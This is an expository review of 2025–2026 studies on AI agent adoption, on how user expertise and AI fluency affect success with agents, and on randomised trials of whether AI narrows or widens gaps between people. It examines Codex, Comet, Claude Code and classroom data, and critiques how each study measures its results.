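Companies that sell agents can directly measure how much people use them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares use of ChatGPT with use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, up to 11 June 2026. Automated classifiers sorted the requests, so the researchers didn't read users' messages. All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and two of them, professors at Columbia and Wharton, worked on the paper as paid contractors.

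Johnston and colleagues report that agent use is growing fast but unevenly, and that people use Codex to get work done more than to get advice. Most of that work is software production, though the range of tasks is wider where adoption is deepest. They also find that heavy users organise their work around large, repeatable tasks that run in parallel.

The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June. The table compares people with personal accounts, people whose employer has a business account, and OpenAI's own staff. Output tokens are the small units of text a model generates, and a skill is a reusable set of instructions for a recurring job.

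| | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran at least two agents at once in a week | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Codex users who used a skill in a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Few people with personal accounts use Codex, but those who do use it heavily. The first two rows imply that each generates at least about twenty times as many tokens with Codex as the average personal user does with ChatGPT. They also run several agents at once about as often as business users do. Personal and business users therefore differ greatly in whether they use an agent, but much less in how they use it.

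The figure of under 1 percent somewhat understates agent use, because ChatGPT sometimes acts as an agent too. In the week before 11 June, 21.9 percent of ChatGPT's turns involved at least one outside tool, compared with 60.3 percent of Codex's.

A minority within each profession also accounts for most of its agent work, so a typical member may have little experience of it. The average engineer with a business account got 26.8 percent of their tokens from Codex, but Codex produced 88.3 percent of these engineers' combined tokens. Among legal staff, the figures were 1.9 and 17.6 percent.

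Users are giving agents larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of Codex users with personal accounts sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6 percent did. An AI classifier estimated these durations for a small sample of users who let OpenAI train on their data. This matters for the understanding gap because a user who delegates a day's work has a day's worth of the agent's choices to catch up on. At OpenAI, employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, more than anyone could have followed step by step. They may still have checked the results thoroughly, but logs of running time don't show whether they did.

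Johnston and colleagues give several reasons why OpenAI isn't typical. Its employees know the newest models well and can use them without limits. Management supports the use of agents, training is common, and colleagues share what works. Many of their tasks are also close to the systems the company builds. Johnston and colleagues treat OpenAI as an indication of what agent use may look like once obstacles such as usage limits and lack of training are small. A hospital or a garden shop might remove all of these obstacles and still have less work that suits an agent, since much of its work, such as a treatment plan, can't be tested immediately the way software often can.

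### Who uses a browser agent, and for what

Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied Comet, a web browser that the AI search company Perplexity makes for a wider public. Comet has an agent that can edit documents, send emails and buy things. Jeremy Yang is at Harvard Business School, and co-author Jerry Ma is at Perplexity. The study used records of millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries from 9 July to 22 October 2025, excluding business customers. It counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, so a web search did not qualify.

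Perplexity opened Comet to subscribers to its $200-a-month plan and some people on a waiting list in July, to subscribers to its $20 plan starting in August, and to everyone on 2 October. Yang and colleagues report that users in the July group made, on average, nine times as many agentic queries as those in the October group. They interpret this as the usual pattern of early adopters driving the use of a new technology.

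But much of the ninefold difference probably reflects how long each group had access. The July group had fifteen weeks to make queries, and the October group had less than three. About half of all agentic queries came after 2 October. The October group made 32.7 percent of the total, so earlier users made about 17 percent in those weeks. Earlier users were 32.6 percent of all users and the October group 67.4 percent, so the two groups made nearly the same number of agentic queries per person once everyone had access. This is rough, because some early users may have left and many newcomers arrived partway through. The July group, which is only part of the earlier users, may also have stayed far ahead.

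Across countries, the number of agent users per million people correlated strongly with income (r = 0.85) and with average years of schooling (r = 0.75). These correlations partly reflect where people use Perplexity at all. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, notes that studies of Claude and ChatGPT find a similar link with income, but that existing research mostly covers US-based platforms. In such data, a country whose people use Chinese agents would appear to have few agent users.

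On Comet, people in marketing and sales made 46 percent more agentic queries than expected from their share of users, managers and entrepreneurs made 38 percent more, and technical workers made only 12 percent more. Workers in public service and safety made 47 percent fewer. A classifier inferred people's occupations from their queries, except for students, whose status a third party verified. A nurse who used Comet only to promote a weekend business could therefore count as a marketer.

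Productivity tasks such as editing documents and managing accounts made up 36 percent of agentic queries on Comet, learning and research 21 percent, media 16 percent and shopping 10 percent. Programming was under 4 percent. The most common single task, at 9 percent, was help with course exercises. That category could include both a student who wants one step explained and a student who wants the whole quiz filled in, a distinction that would matter to a teacher. Yang and colleagues worry that uneven use of agents could widen existing differences in productivity and learning, but they did not measure either.

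### The same request to a search tool and an agent

People give agents different tasks from the ones they give chatbots, which makes the two hard to compare. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using 10,000 pairs of sessions from Perplexity's records between 27 February and 27 May 2026. In each pair, the same user had sent an almost identical opening request to Search, Perplexity's conversational tool, and to Computer, its agent. Perplexity did the study with Harvard Business School researchers, according to its announcement, which beSpacific reprinted.

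Computer worked on its own for an average of 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds. Yang and colleagues estimate that Computer cut the time per task from 269 minutes to 36, and the cost by 94 percent. The study did not time people, so the 269 minutes depend on assumptions about how long an experienced person would take for each step Computer carried out. The 36 minutes are the agent's 26 plus 10 assumed for human oversight.

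The 10 minutes assumed for studying the result matter most for understanding. If a user spent an hour on this instead, the task would take 86 minutes, still about two thirds less than 269. On these estimates, people could take the time to understand much more of an agent's work than 10 minutes allows and still finish sooner than without the agent. The estimates don't show whether people do this, which depends on their habits and motives.

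The records do contain some evidence of supervision. In an essay also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang reports that Computer paused to consult the user in 38 percent of sessions, compared with 0.8 percent for Search. Most often the pause was for approval of an action, but 16.9 percent of sessions included an open clarifying question. The garden shop's owner might have learned about the landscaper's order from such a question. Follow-up requests to Computer were also more often about checking or extending the work than those to Search.

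Users stopped Computer in 3.7 percent of sessions and Search in 3.4 percent, although Computer ran far longer. Yang concludes that people largely trust the agent to finish, but users may equally have been doing something else, or have seen nothing wrong because they couldn't follow what was happening. Users also showed dissatisfaction 55 percent less often with Computer than with Search. The researchers inferred this from the tone of the user's next message, which wouldn't reveal errors the user had missed.

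Yang and colleagues also found that people took on a wider range of work with the agent. Requests to Computer fell outside the user's main occupation more often than requests to Search, and required more complex thinking. In a sample of 5,000 users, 23 percent of requests to Computer involved a kind of work that did not appear in the sampled requests to Search. Some of this work may be missing from Search because Search can't do it, and users may have done it by hand or with other software instead.

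An agent can narrow the gap between users' results while widening the gap between what a user has and what she understands. Suppose a shop owner who can't program asks an agent to build an online shop. Previously she would have needed a programmer, but now she has a site that takes orders almost as well as one a programmer would have made with the same agent. However, a programmer could read the code and notice that it stores customers' card numbers unprotected, and she can't. She knows as much as she did before, but she now has a website she doesn't fully understand.

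Yang argues that agents suit tasks that are hard to produce but relatively easy to verify. The owner can check that the site takes orders by buying a rose bush from herself, but she can't easily check how it handles card numbers. How much harm comes from working outside one's field depends on how many tasks include something the user can't easily check, and Perplexity's records don't show that.

People who adopted Computer went on to make more Search queries per day than similar people who did not. This is some evidence against the fear that people stop being curious when they delegate work to agents, at least among early adopters, who Yang says tended to be already experienced with AI.

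### What people know about AI

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 American adults, 48 percent said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26 percent in 2022. Asked which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29 percent named chatbots, the most common answer, and 8 percent named robots or science fiction. Agents do not appear among the answers that at least 3 percent of people gave.

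Pew Research Center found that about half of adults use chatbots, and about half of those users do so daily. 18 percent of adults said they were very or extremely confident in using chatbots, which is more than a third of those who use them.

These are people's own reports of what they have heard and how confident they feel, and someone can be confident because they have only tried easy things. The market research firm National Research Group asked about something closer to the awareness gap and found that most AI users don't really know what the technology could do for them beyond basic search, according to MediaPost's *Growth Of Sophisticated AI Use By Consumers Lags* (2026).

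Karpathy's remark about people who judge AI by one session with free ChatGPT suggests an explanation for the gap: they have used a very different product from the people who pay for agents. On this view, it isn't unreasonable for someone who watched a chatbot get a date wrong to discount enthusiastic reports about AI, since they have good evidence about that chatbot. More publicity would then do little to close the gap, but spending an afternoon using an agent might help a lot.

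A survey by Anthropic supports only part of this. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff mostly the same questions in August. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, which is evidence against the idea that a lack of first-hand experience hides AI's abilities from the public. They differed over how much AI helped them. Among US adults who used AI at work, 26 percent said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic staff. They also differed about the future. Over half of staff but only 5 percent of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030.

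The two groups have had different experiences, as Karpathy says, but the public's view of AI's current abilities may be less outdated than he thinks. But people can get a correct general impression from the news without knowing which of their own tasks an agent could do. Anthropic's staff also have jobs that suit AI unusually well and a financial interest in its success, so their larger savings don't necessarily come from knowing more.

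Some people who know a great deal about agents avoid them. Axios identified a group of "resisters" who understand AI, believe they know where it is heading and want no part of it. In usage records, they would look the same as people who have never heard of agents.

### Price, permission and know-how

In its July account of an AI class divide, Axios described tiers of access, from free users through paying and heavy users to people with early previews and insiders who test models that others cannot use. The obstacles between tiers include price and permission. OpenAI first released its Sol model only to trusted partners and selected organisations, and Anthropic still restricted Mythos to a small number of them. In June, US export controls took Anthropic's Fable offline worldwide for nearly three weeks, during which ordinary customers could not use it however much they paid or however skilled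 they were.

Axios compared the divide to electricity, which reached nearly 90 percent of American urban homes by 1930 but only about 10 percent of farms. Federal loans later paid for lines to the farms. The comparison fits the barriers of price and permission but not know-how, because a farmer with a new power line only had to flip a switch. Axios also says that most people don't know what to do with frontier AI even where it is free.

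The usage records suggest that price explains only part of the difference. OpenAI extended Codex to free accounts during the period that Johnston and colleagues studied, yet fewer than 1 percent of active personal users used it, though free plans may allow too little use to be worthwhile. Business accounts are a better test because the employer pays, and most people with those accounts didn't use Codex either. Johnston and colleagues argue that use depends on workers' access to the relevant files, managers' expectations, people's skills and whether somebody can review the results. Only some of these are matters of knowledge. For example, a lawyer without access to the firm's documents has little use for an agent, however much they know about it.

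In January 2026, OpenAI's own lawyers and recruiters had unlimited access to Codex and worked among some of the best-informed people in the world on AI agents, yet almost none of their AI output came from it. In departments like theirs, Codex accounted for about a fifth of output by early April and about three quarters within another month. During those months the company ran training sessions and gathered regular feedback, but Codex also became better suited to office work, so it's impossible to say how much of the change came from what people learned.

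## Records of agent sessions on who succeeds

Usage records show who starts an agent and for what, but rarely whether the work succeeded, so researchers need the sessions themselves to study success. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (16 June 2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Its conclusion that domain expertise matters more than coding proficiency depends on how well a model can judge people and their results from a transcript.

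### How a model rated each session

Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, read each transcript and answered a fixed set of questions about it. The researchers saw only figures for groups of users, not the transcripts.

The model labeled each meaningful decision in a session as made by the user or by Claude. Planning decisions determine the goal, the general approach and when the work is finished. Execution decisions settle the details, such as what code to write and which files to put it in. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

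A typical session had about four turns. In each turn, the user's prompt led to around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and about 2,400 words of output. A full session therefore produced nearly 10,000 words, which take about forty minutes to read, so a user who skims will miss many of the execution decisions. Some of those decisions matter more than the plan. For example, the garden shop owner makes the main planning decision when she asks for a June forecast, but the forecast changes by 330 units if the agent drops the landscaper's order while cleaning the data.

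The model also rated how expert the user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating was based on how precisely users framed their instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. It applies to the task, not the person's career. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catch the case it mishandles at month-end.

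The accountant illustrates what Anthropic means by domain expertise, but the three signals also reflect AI fluency. Someone good at working with AI who knew only a little accounting might also rate highly. The ratings are therefore better evidence that something about the user matters than that subject knowledge does.

Anthropic could not ask people whether they got what they wanted, so it had the model judge whether each person had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the model judged it successful and found at least one piece of hard evidence. This could be passing tests, a saved change to the project that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. The researchers left out the 7.7 percent of sessions that had no clear goal.

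### Novices, intermediates and experts

The rates in the table come from comparing sessions with the same month, subject and kind of work, a similar estimated value, and users who were alike in whether they had a software-related occupation. A session hit trouble if the model detected clear evidence that something had gone wrong, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. It counted as abandoned if it then failed with no code written.

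| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Experts reached verified success more than twice as often as novices, a gap of roughly 18 percentage points. They reached at least partial success only about 1.2 times as often, but that gap was still roughly 15 points. Novices may leave less hard evidence of success, for example because they don't use programmers' software for saving and tracking changes, but that cannot explain the gap in partial success, which requires no such evidence. Novices failed outright in 23 percent of sessions, compared with 8 or 9 percent for users at intermediate level and above.

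Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, where verified success rises by at least 13 points, compared with no more than 5 between intermediate and expert. Abandonment falls to 5–7 percent above the novice level. On these figures, the shop owner would get most of the benefit from a working grasp of what can distort June sales, without becoming a statistician.

Experts also got more work out of each prompt. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, while a typical novice prompt led to 5 actions and 600 words. Much of this difference reflects what experts use the agent for and which model they choose. After accounting for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic estimates that each step up the scale increases actions by 9 percent and output by 13 percent. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that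 compounds to about 40 percent more actions and 60 percent more output, compared with 140 percent and more than 400 percent before the adjustment.

Experts get into trouble less often than novices, and the estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubles from the bottom of the scale to the top. Anthropic warns that part of the gap in recovery may exist because novices get stuck on routine problems and experts on hard ones. Harder problems alone should make experts recover less often, which would hide some of their advantage. But a novice who gets stuck on a routine problem may also be more confused than most novices, which would exaggerate the experts' advantage.

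### Programmers and everyone else

The model could infer the user's occupation in about 70 percent of sessions, from clues such as file names, vocabulary and legal or clinical documents. It was instructed not to treat coding as evidence that someone was a professional programmer. Users in software-related occupations reached verified success in 30 percent of their sessions, and other users in 26 percent. In sessions that produced code, the rates were 34 and 29 percent for verified success, and 89 and 88 percent for at least partial success. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group. The five-point gap in verified success stayed the same over the seven months, although both groups became more successful.

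Anthropic has no figures from before agents existed, but most lawyers and accountants could not have written a working program then, so agents have almost certainly narrowed this gap a great deal. The gap may still be larger than five points in the wider population, because lawyers who use coding agents are not typical of their profession. The occupational figures are also plain averages, without the adjustments made to the figures for expertise, so lawyers may look closer to engineers because they attempt simpler programs. The groups could also seem more alike if some programmers are misclassified. For example, one who builds a booking tool for a friend's restaurant could be mistaken for a restaurateur. Anthropic suggests that the managers' results may reflect experience directing others' work, or just a greater tendency to tell Claude when they have what they asked for, which counts as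 hard evidence of success.

Users who have similar success with an agent may still differ in how well they understand the work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports a user study in which novices with a coding agent submitted code as accurate as experts' but understood it less.

Anthropic's main text doesn't report whether the gap between novices and experts changed over time, despite the word "persistent" in the title. It combines the data from all seven months. Anthropic says that a future decline in the returns to expertise would suggest that models had started to supply the judgment users now bring. The gap between occupations held steady, but this doesn't show that the gap between novices and experts did too, because a trained programmer can be a novice at a particular task and an accountant can be an expert at it.

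### When the result affects the rating

The adjustments make the tasks more comparable, but the model still rated the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so success may have influenced the expertise rating. If a session runs smoothly, Claude has little reason to correct the user, and the user's instructions may look precise because they worked.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 users are equally skilled, and 300 of them succeed. The model's ratings are slightly biased by the outcome, so it rates 60 percent of the successful users as experts, but only 40 percent of the unsuccessful ones. The "experts" then include 180 people who succeeded and 280 who failed, a success rate of 39 percent. The "novices" include 120 who succeeded and 420 who failed, a rate of 22 percent. Expertise appears to raise the success rate by about three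 quarters, even though it had no effect.

The bias could also run the other way. Users can correct Claude only after it makes a mistake, so a session with many mistakes gives experts more chances to show what they know. Rating expertise from the first prompt alone would avoid both problems, because Claude has not yet succeeded or failed at anything. Rating it from the same person's other sessions on the same subject would too, but this sample averages fewer than two sessions per person.

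To check the ratings, Anthropic compared them with data that the software records automatically. More than 90 percent of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes, but the kind of work is much easier to recognise than the user's expertise. The classifiers also agreed with a stronger model on the majority of sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that its ratings are hard to validate, because the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

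Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, ran into a similar difficulty with chatbot conversations. They had two models read raw transcripts and decide whether each conversation had failed, and whether the user had given any sign of it. The models agreed on 86 percent of the conversations, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. Potts and Sudhof considered this too low, so they had the models first tag specific signals, such as a user expressing frustration, and then classify each conversation from a summary of the tags. This raised kappa to 0.84.

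Purely random errors in Anthropic's ratings would make the gap between novices and experts look smaller than it is. An error that affects the ratings of both expertise and success, as in the example, could make the gap look larger.

### What a successful session can hide

Transcripts end before anyone uses the work, but *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) goes slightly further by linking sessions to the code that users eventually saved. Its dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions, about 69 percent of them with Claude Code, from open-source programmers who had agreed to public logging. Anthropic drew many of its published examples from this dataset.

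A model gave 87.5 percent of these sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. Two people rated a sample of 100 sessions, and their average score was at least 50 for 88 of them, so the model's scores seem reasonable overall. But only 59.4 percent of the code that agents wrote remained in what users saved. Agents rewrote some of the rest, which is normal in drafting, but users deleted about 30 percent of everything the agents had written.

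A saved change shows only that the user accepted the code. When agents wrote nearly all the saved code, 65.0 percent of their lines survived, compared with 55.9 percent when users and agents both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could mean better code or less scrutiny. Per saved line, code from sessions where agents wrote nearly everything introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities as code that people wrote themselves. Anthropic's definition could count the shop owner's session as a verified success even though the new website stores card numbers unprotected.

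Passing tests are weaker evidence that code works when the agent also chose the tests. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, cites an earlier study in which developers using agents inside code editors left the agent to understand and check the code as well as write it.

Other parts of the SWE-chat records are more encouraging about users' understanding. Users most often made one specific request, to explain existing code or behaviour, which accounted for 18.2 percent of prompts, compared with 12.1 percent for new code. They also corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns. However, these users were early adopters working on public projects, and they probably pay more attention to code than most people who now use agents.

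Claude Code is also spreading to work where hard evidence of success is scarcer. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10 to 20 percent. A sales forecast usually has no test to pass, so verification depends more on the user saying it is good, and a user who has forgotten a relevant fact may approve a bad forecast.

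Anthropic left out sessions run through other companies' code editors, sessions in which a user gives a single command and lets the agent run, and sessions in which another program calls the agent. It excluded them because much of this use is automated and it could not follow a user's session from beginning to end. Such use is a substantial share of activity. Experts may well do more of it, since it takes some skill to set up, and if so, the study misses part of what they gain. The study also misses the sessions in which people watch the agent least, where the understanding gap may be widest.

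### Fluent users and invisible failures

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, studied skill with AI directly but did not measure domain expertise. Their data come from WildChat, which gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their conversations anonymously. They sampled 1,000 English conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025. This left 20,969 conversations after they removed two unusual groups, one built on a viral prompt for generating images and the other apparently from a bot in a gaming chat. All were chatbot conversations, many of them old, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

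Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's fluency in each conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high. It looked for habits that show fluency, such as refining a request over several turns, and habits that show a lack of it, such as passively accepting an answer. Potts and Sudhof used the signal-based method from their earlier study to find failures. A failure is visible if the user gives an overt sign of it and invisible otherwise.

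Conversations by highly fluent users failed 64 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for users of minimal fluency. But 85.6 percent of the minimal group's failures were invisible, compared with 22.1 percent of the high group's. Potts and Sudhof's explanation is that fluent users attempt harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5, and push back when the AI goes wrong.

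The contrast shrinks when all conversations are counted, not just the failed ones. Invisible failures occurred in about 21 percent of the minimal group's conversations (85.6 percent of the 24 percent that failed) and 14 percent of the high group's (22.1 percent of the 64 percent that failed). The high group also had more mixed failures, where the user reacted to only some of the problems. With these included, about 26 percent of the high group's conversations contained a failure that the user never pointed out, slightly more than in the minimal group.

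Part of the result also follows from the definitions. The model rated users as fluent partly because they questioned and refined answers, and a failure became visible when the user objected. People who object a lot will therefore tend to have both high fluency and visible failures. Short conversations strengthen this effect, because someone who asks for the capital of Peru has no reason to refine the answer and probably won't send a second message to complain.

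An invisible failure may also be obvious to the user. In their earlier study of 100,000 WildChat conversations, Potts and Sudhof classified 79 percent of failures as invisible. The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without a resolution. Some of these users were misled, but others left because they saw that the answer was useless. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share was 50 percent. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old requests to four newer models and found fewer failures, most of them still invisible. But each of these test conversations consisted of one request and one answer, so the user had no chance to react, which made it almost inevitable that most failures would be invisible.

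Potts and Sudhof used a regression to test whether fluency goes with success when task complexity, the number of turns and the subject area are held constant. They counted a conversation as successful if it contained no sign of failure. Each step up the fluency scale raised the odds of success by about 12 percent. Going from minimal to high fluency would raise a 67 percent chance of success, which is about the average, to about 74 percent. One extra point of complexity lowered the odds by about 40 percent, more than going from minimal to high fluency could offset.

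Even this modest benefit depends on holding the number of turns constant, which is questionable. Fluent users have longer conversations partly because they keep refining their requests, so length is partly a result of fluency. Conversations also grow longer because they are going badly. Comparing only conversations of the same length could therefore understate or exaggerate the benefit of fluency.

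Passive acceptance could do more harm with an agent than it did in these conversations, since one misunderstanding can affect dozens of actions before the user sees anything. But an agent can also run its own code and find some errors that a chatbot would have left for the user. Potts and Sudhof classed 93 percent of highly fluent conversations as collaborative, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the least fluent ones, in which users mostly delegated. Yet experts using Claude Code set off more work with each prompt than novices did, so fluency doesn't necessarily mean giving the AI less to do. Both findings can hold if skilled users hand over much of the execution but stay involved in planning and checking.

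### Six months of experience

If the habits of fluent users come with practice, people who have used AI for longer should do better. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March report of the Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, examined this by comparing users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The report draws on a million conversations held from 5 to 12 February through Claude's chat service and software that calls Anthropic's models, so it covers much more than agents.

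The longer-standing users' success rate was about 5 percentage points higher, a relative difference of 10 percent. The gap was about 3 points among conversations on the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a company, and about 4 points when Anthropic also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country. Claude judged success here too, but without the hard evidence that verified success requires in the June study.

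Longer-standing users also went back and forth with Claude more and gave fewer one-off directives, and the share of their use that was for work was 7 percentage points higher. This could be because people learn how to get what they want from AI, because the people who signed up early were more technical to begin with, or both.

Less successful users may also have left, and Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't observe people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude. Suppose 100 people join, half of whom succeed in 65 percent of their conversations and half in 45 percent, for an average of 55 percent. Nobody improves, but after six months 35 of the more successful users remain and only 15 of the others. The remaining users average 59 percent, which is 4 points higher than a new group with the original mix would average. This gap is as large as Anthropic's adjusted difference.

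Anthropic's controls rule out the simplest alternative to learning, that people who have been users longer bring easier kinds of tasks. The controls cannot correct for users who left, because those users have no conversations in the data. Anthropic expects to separate learning from the other explanations as it collects more data.

The explanation matters for how long the gap will last. If people learn by using AI, newcomers who persist can expect to catch up. If the difference instead comes from who stays, a newcomer who struggles may gain little from persisting without help, and the people who most needed that help will already have quit.

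## Randomised trials on whether AI narrows or widens gaps between people

Session records show how well people do with AI, but not how well the same people would have done without it. In a randomised trial, participants are assigned at random to work with or without AI. With enough participants, the two groups start out similar on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so the group without AI shows how well the other group would have done without it.

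*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) shows how comparing workers with and without AI can mislead when access isn't randomised. Managers chose which customer-support workers got an AI assistant. Workers with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, and workers who never got it resolved 1.7. But the chosen workers were already resolving 2.0 an hour, so more than a third of the difference existed before the AI arrived.

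To find out whether AI narrows a gap, researchers measure everyone's skill at the start and then compare the AI's effect on people of different skill. A common way is to fit this equation:

result = a + b·AI + c·skill + d·(AI × skill)

The variable AI is 1 for people who have AI and 0 for everyone else, and skill is how far a person is above or below average. The effect of AI on a person of average skill is b, and d is how much that effect changes with each extra unit of skill. AI narrows the gap if d is negative and widens it if d is positive.

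*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial by Google and Fab AI in maths lessons in Sierra Leone, shows that AI can help both weaker and stronger pupils while widening the gap between them. The average effect was 0.258 standard deviations, and it rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation by which a pupil started above average. A pupil who started one standard deviation below average therefore gained about 0.06, while one who started the same distance above gained about 0.45, so the gap between them ended up 0.39 wider than it would have been without AI. If this linear relationship held for the weakest pupils, those who started more than about 1.3 standard deviations below average, roughly one in eleven, would have done worse with AI than without it.

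The group without AI also lets researchers account for luck. People who do badly on a first test partly through bad luck tend to do better on the next one with or without AI. Without a comparison group, that improvement could look like AI helping weaker people. But researchers can't randomise skill, so a trial can show that AI helps stronger pupils more without showing that their knowledge is the reason. Those pupils may also read better or be more confident.

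### Writing and customer support

The early studies mostly found that AI narrowed gaps between people. Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment from early 2023 in which 453 college-educated professionals completed two writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email. Everyone did the first task unaided. Before the second, half signed up for ChatGPT and the other half signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something. Experienced professionals then graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

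ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. The correlation between people's grades on the two tasks was 0.41 in the group without ChatGPT and 0.14 in the group with it. People with low first grades gained one to two points on a seven-point scale, while those with high first grades stayed where they were. Everyone saved about ten minutes, so the gap narrowed in quality but not in time.

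Writing skill mattered less largely because participants wrote so little themselves. A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting ChatGPT's first output unedited. About half edited it, most of them for no more than two minutes. Users' work scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output that the graders also marked. ChatGPT narrowed the gap in results, but the trial gives no reason to think that anyone learned to write better. Noy and Zhang point out that their tasks needed clear, generic prose and no company-specific information. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked such information.

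The customer-support study covered 5,172 workers at a company that sells business software. Their assistant, built on GPT-3, suggested replies during live chats, which workers could ignore. On average, it raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15 percent. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth had no significant change in output and a slight fall in quality. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

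Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the best workers' methods, since its developer gave those workers' past conversations extra weight in training. That would explain why the best workers gained so little, as they already knew these methods.

This was a staggered rollout, not a randomised trial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each worker's change in performance after getting the assistant with changes among workers who didn't yet have it. This accounts for lasting differences between workers, but managers may still have chosen people who were about to improve anyway. The company randomised about 50 workers in a pilot, with similar results. However, the researchers had no data on the pilot's control group, so they used all the other workers without the assistant as the comparison group.

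A gap can also narrow because top performers do worse, so a smaller spread in performance does not always mean progress. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found that AI made service smoother but did not improve how well workers resolved problems, and that it disrupted the work of top performers.

### Advice that users had to judge

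Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, giving some of them a business assistant powered by GPT-4. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in 2026, they report no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15 percent better.

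The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. If an assistant suggests advertising, cutting prices and stocking new goods, all three may sound sensible, but the user has to know which ones the shop can afford. This trial is the clearest experimental case of AI widening the gap between users.

An experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), is partly evidence that AI narrows gaps. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. On a product-development task that suited the model, AI users worked 25 percent faster and produced work of 40 percent higher quality. According to *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), an unsigned guide to this research, consultants who had started below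 average improved by 43 percent and the rest by 17 percent. The gap in absolute scores also narrowed unless the better group had started with more than two and a half times the other group's score, which seems unlikely.

The researchers designed another task so that the AI would get it wrong. Consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes to solve a business case, and 84.5 percent of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0 and 70.6 percent in the two groups with AI. The lead author's explanation, quoted in *Who the Agent Rewards*, is that people would "switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

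This result is an average, so it doesn't show whether the gap widened, though writers often cite it as evidence that it did. The weaker consultants may have lost the most because they couldn't tell that the AI was wrong, or the stronger ones may have, because more of them would have been right without it.

### Students who study with AI

In all of these studies, people could use the AI during the work that was assessed. Students sitting an exam have to rely on their own knowledge, so AI can affect their results only through what they learn.

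The Sierra Leone trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms. In about half the classrooms in each school and grade, chosen at random, teachers used Gemini, Google's chatbot, in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, using a mode called Guided Learning, in which 76 percent of Gemini's messages posed guiding questions and only 2 percent gave solutions. Ghahramani (2026) announced the results in June in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* and acknowledged the "achievement gap" as a challenge.

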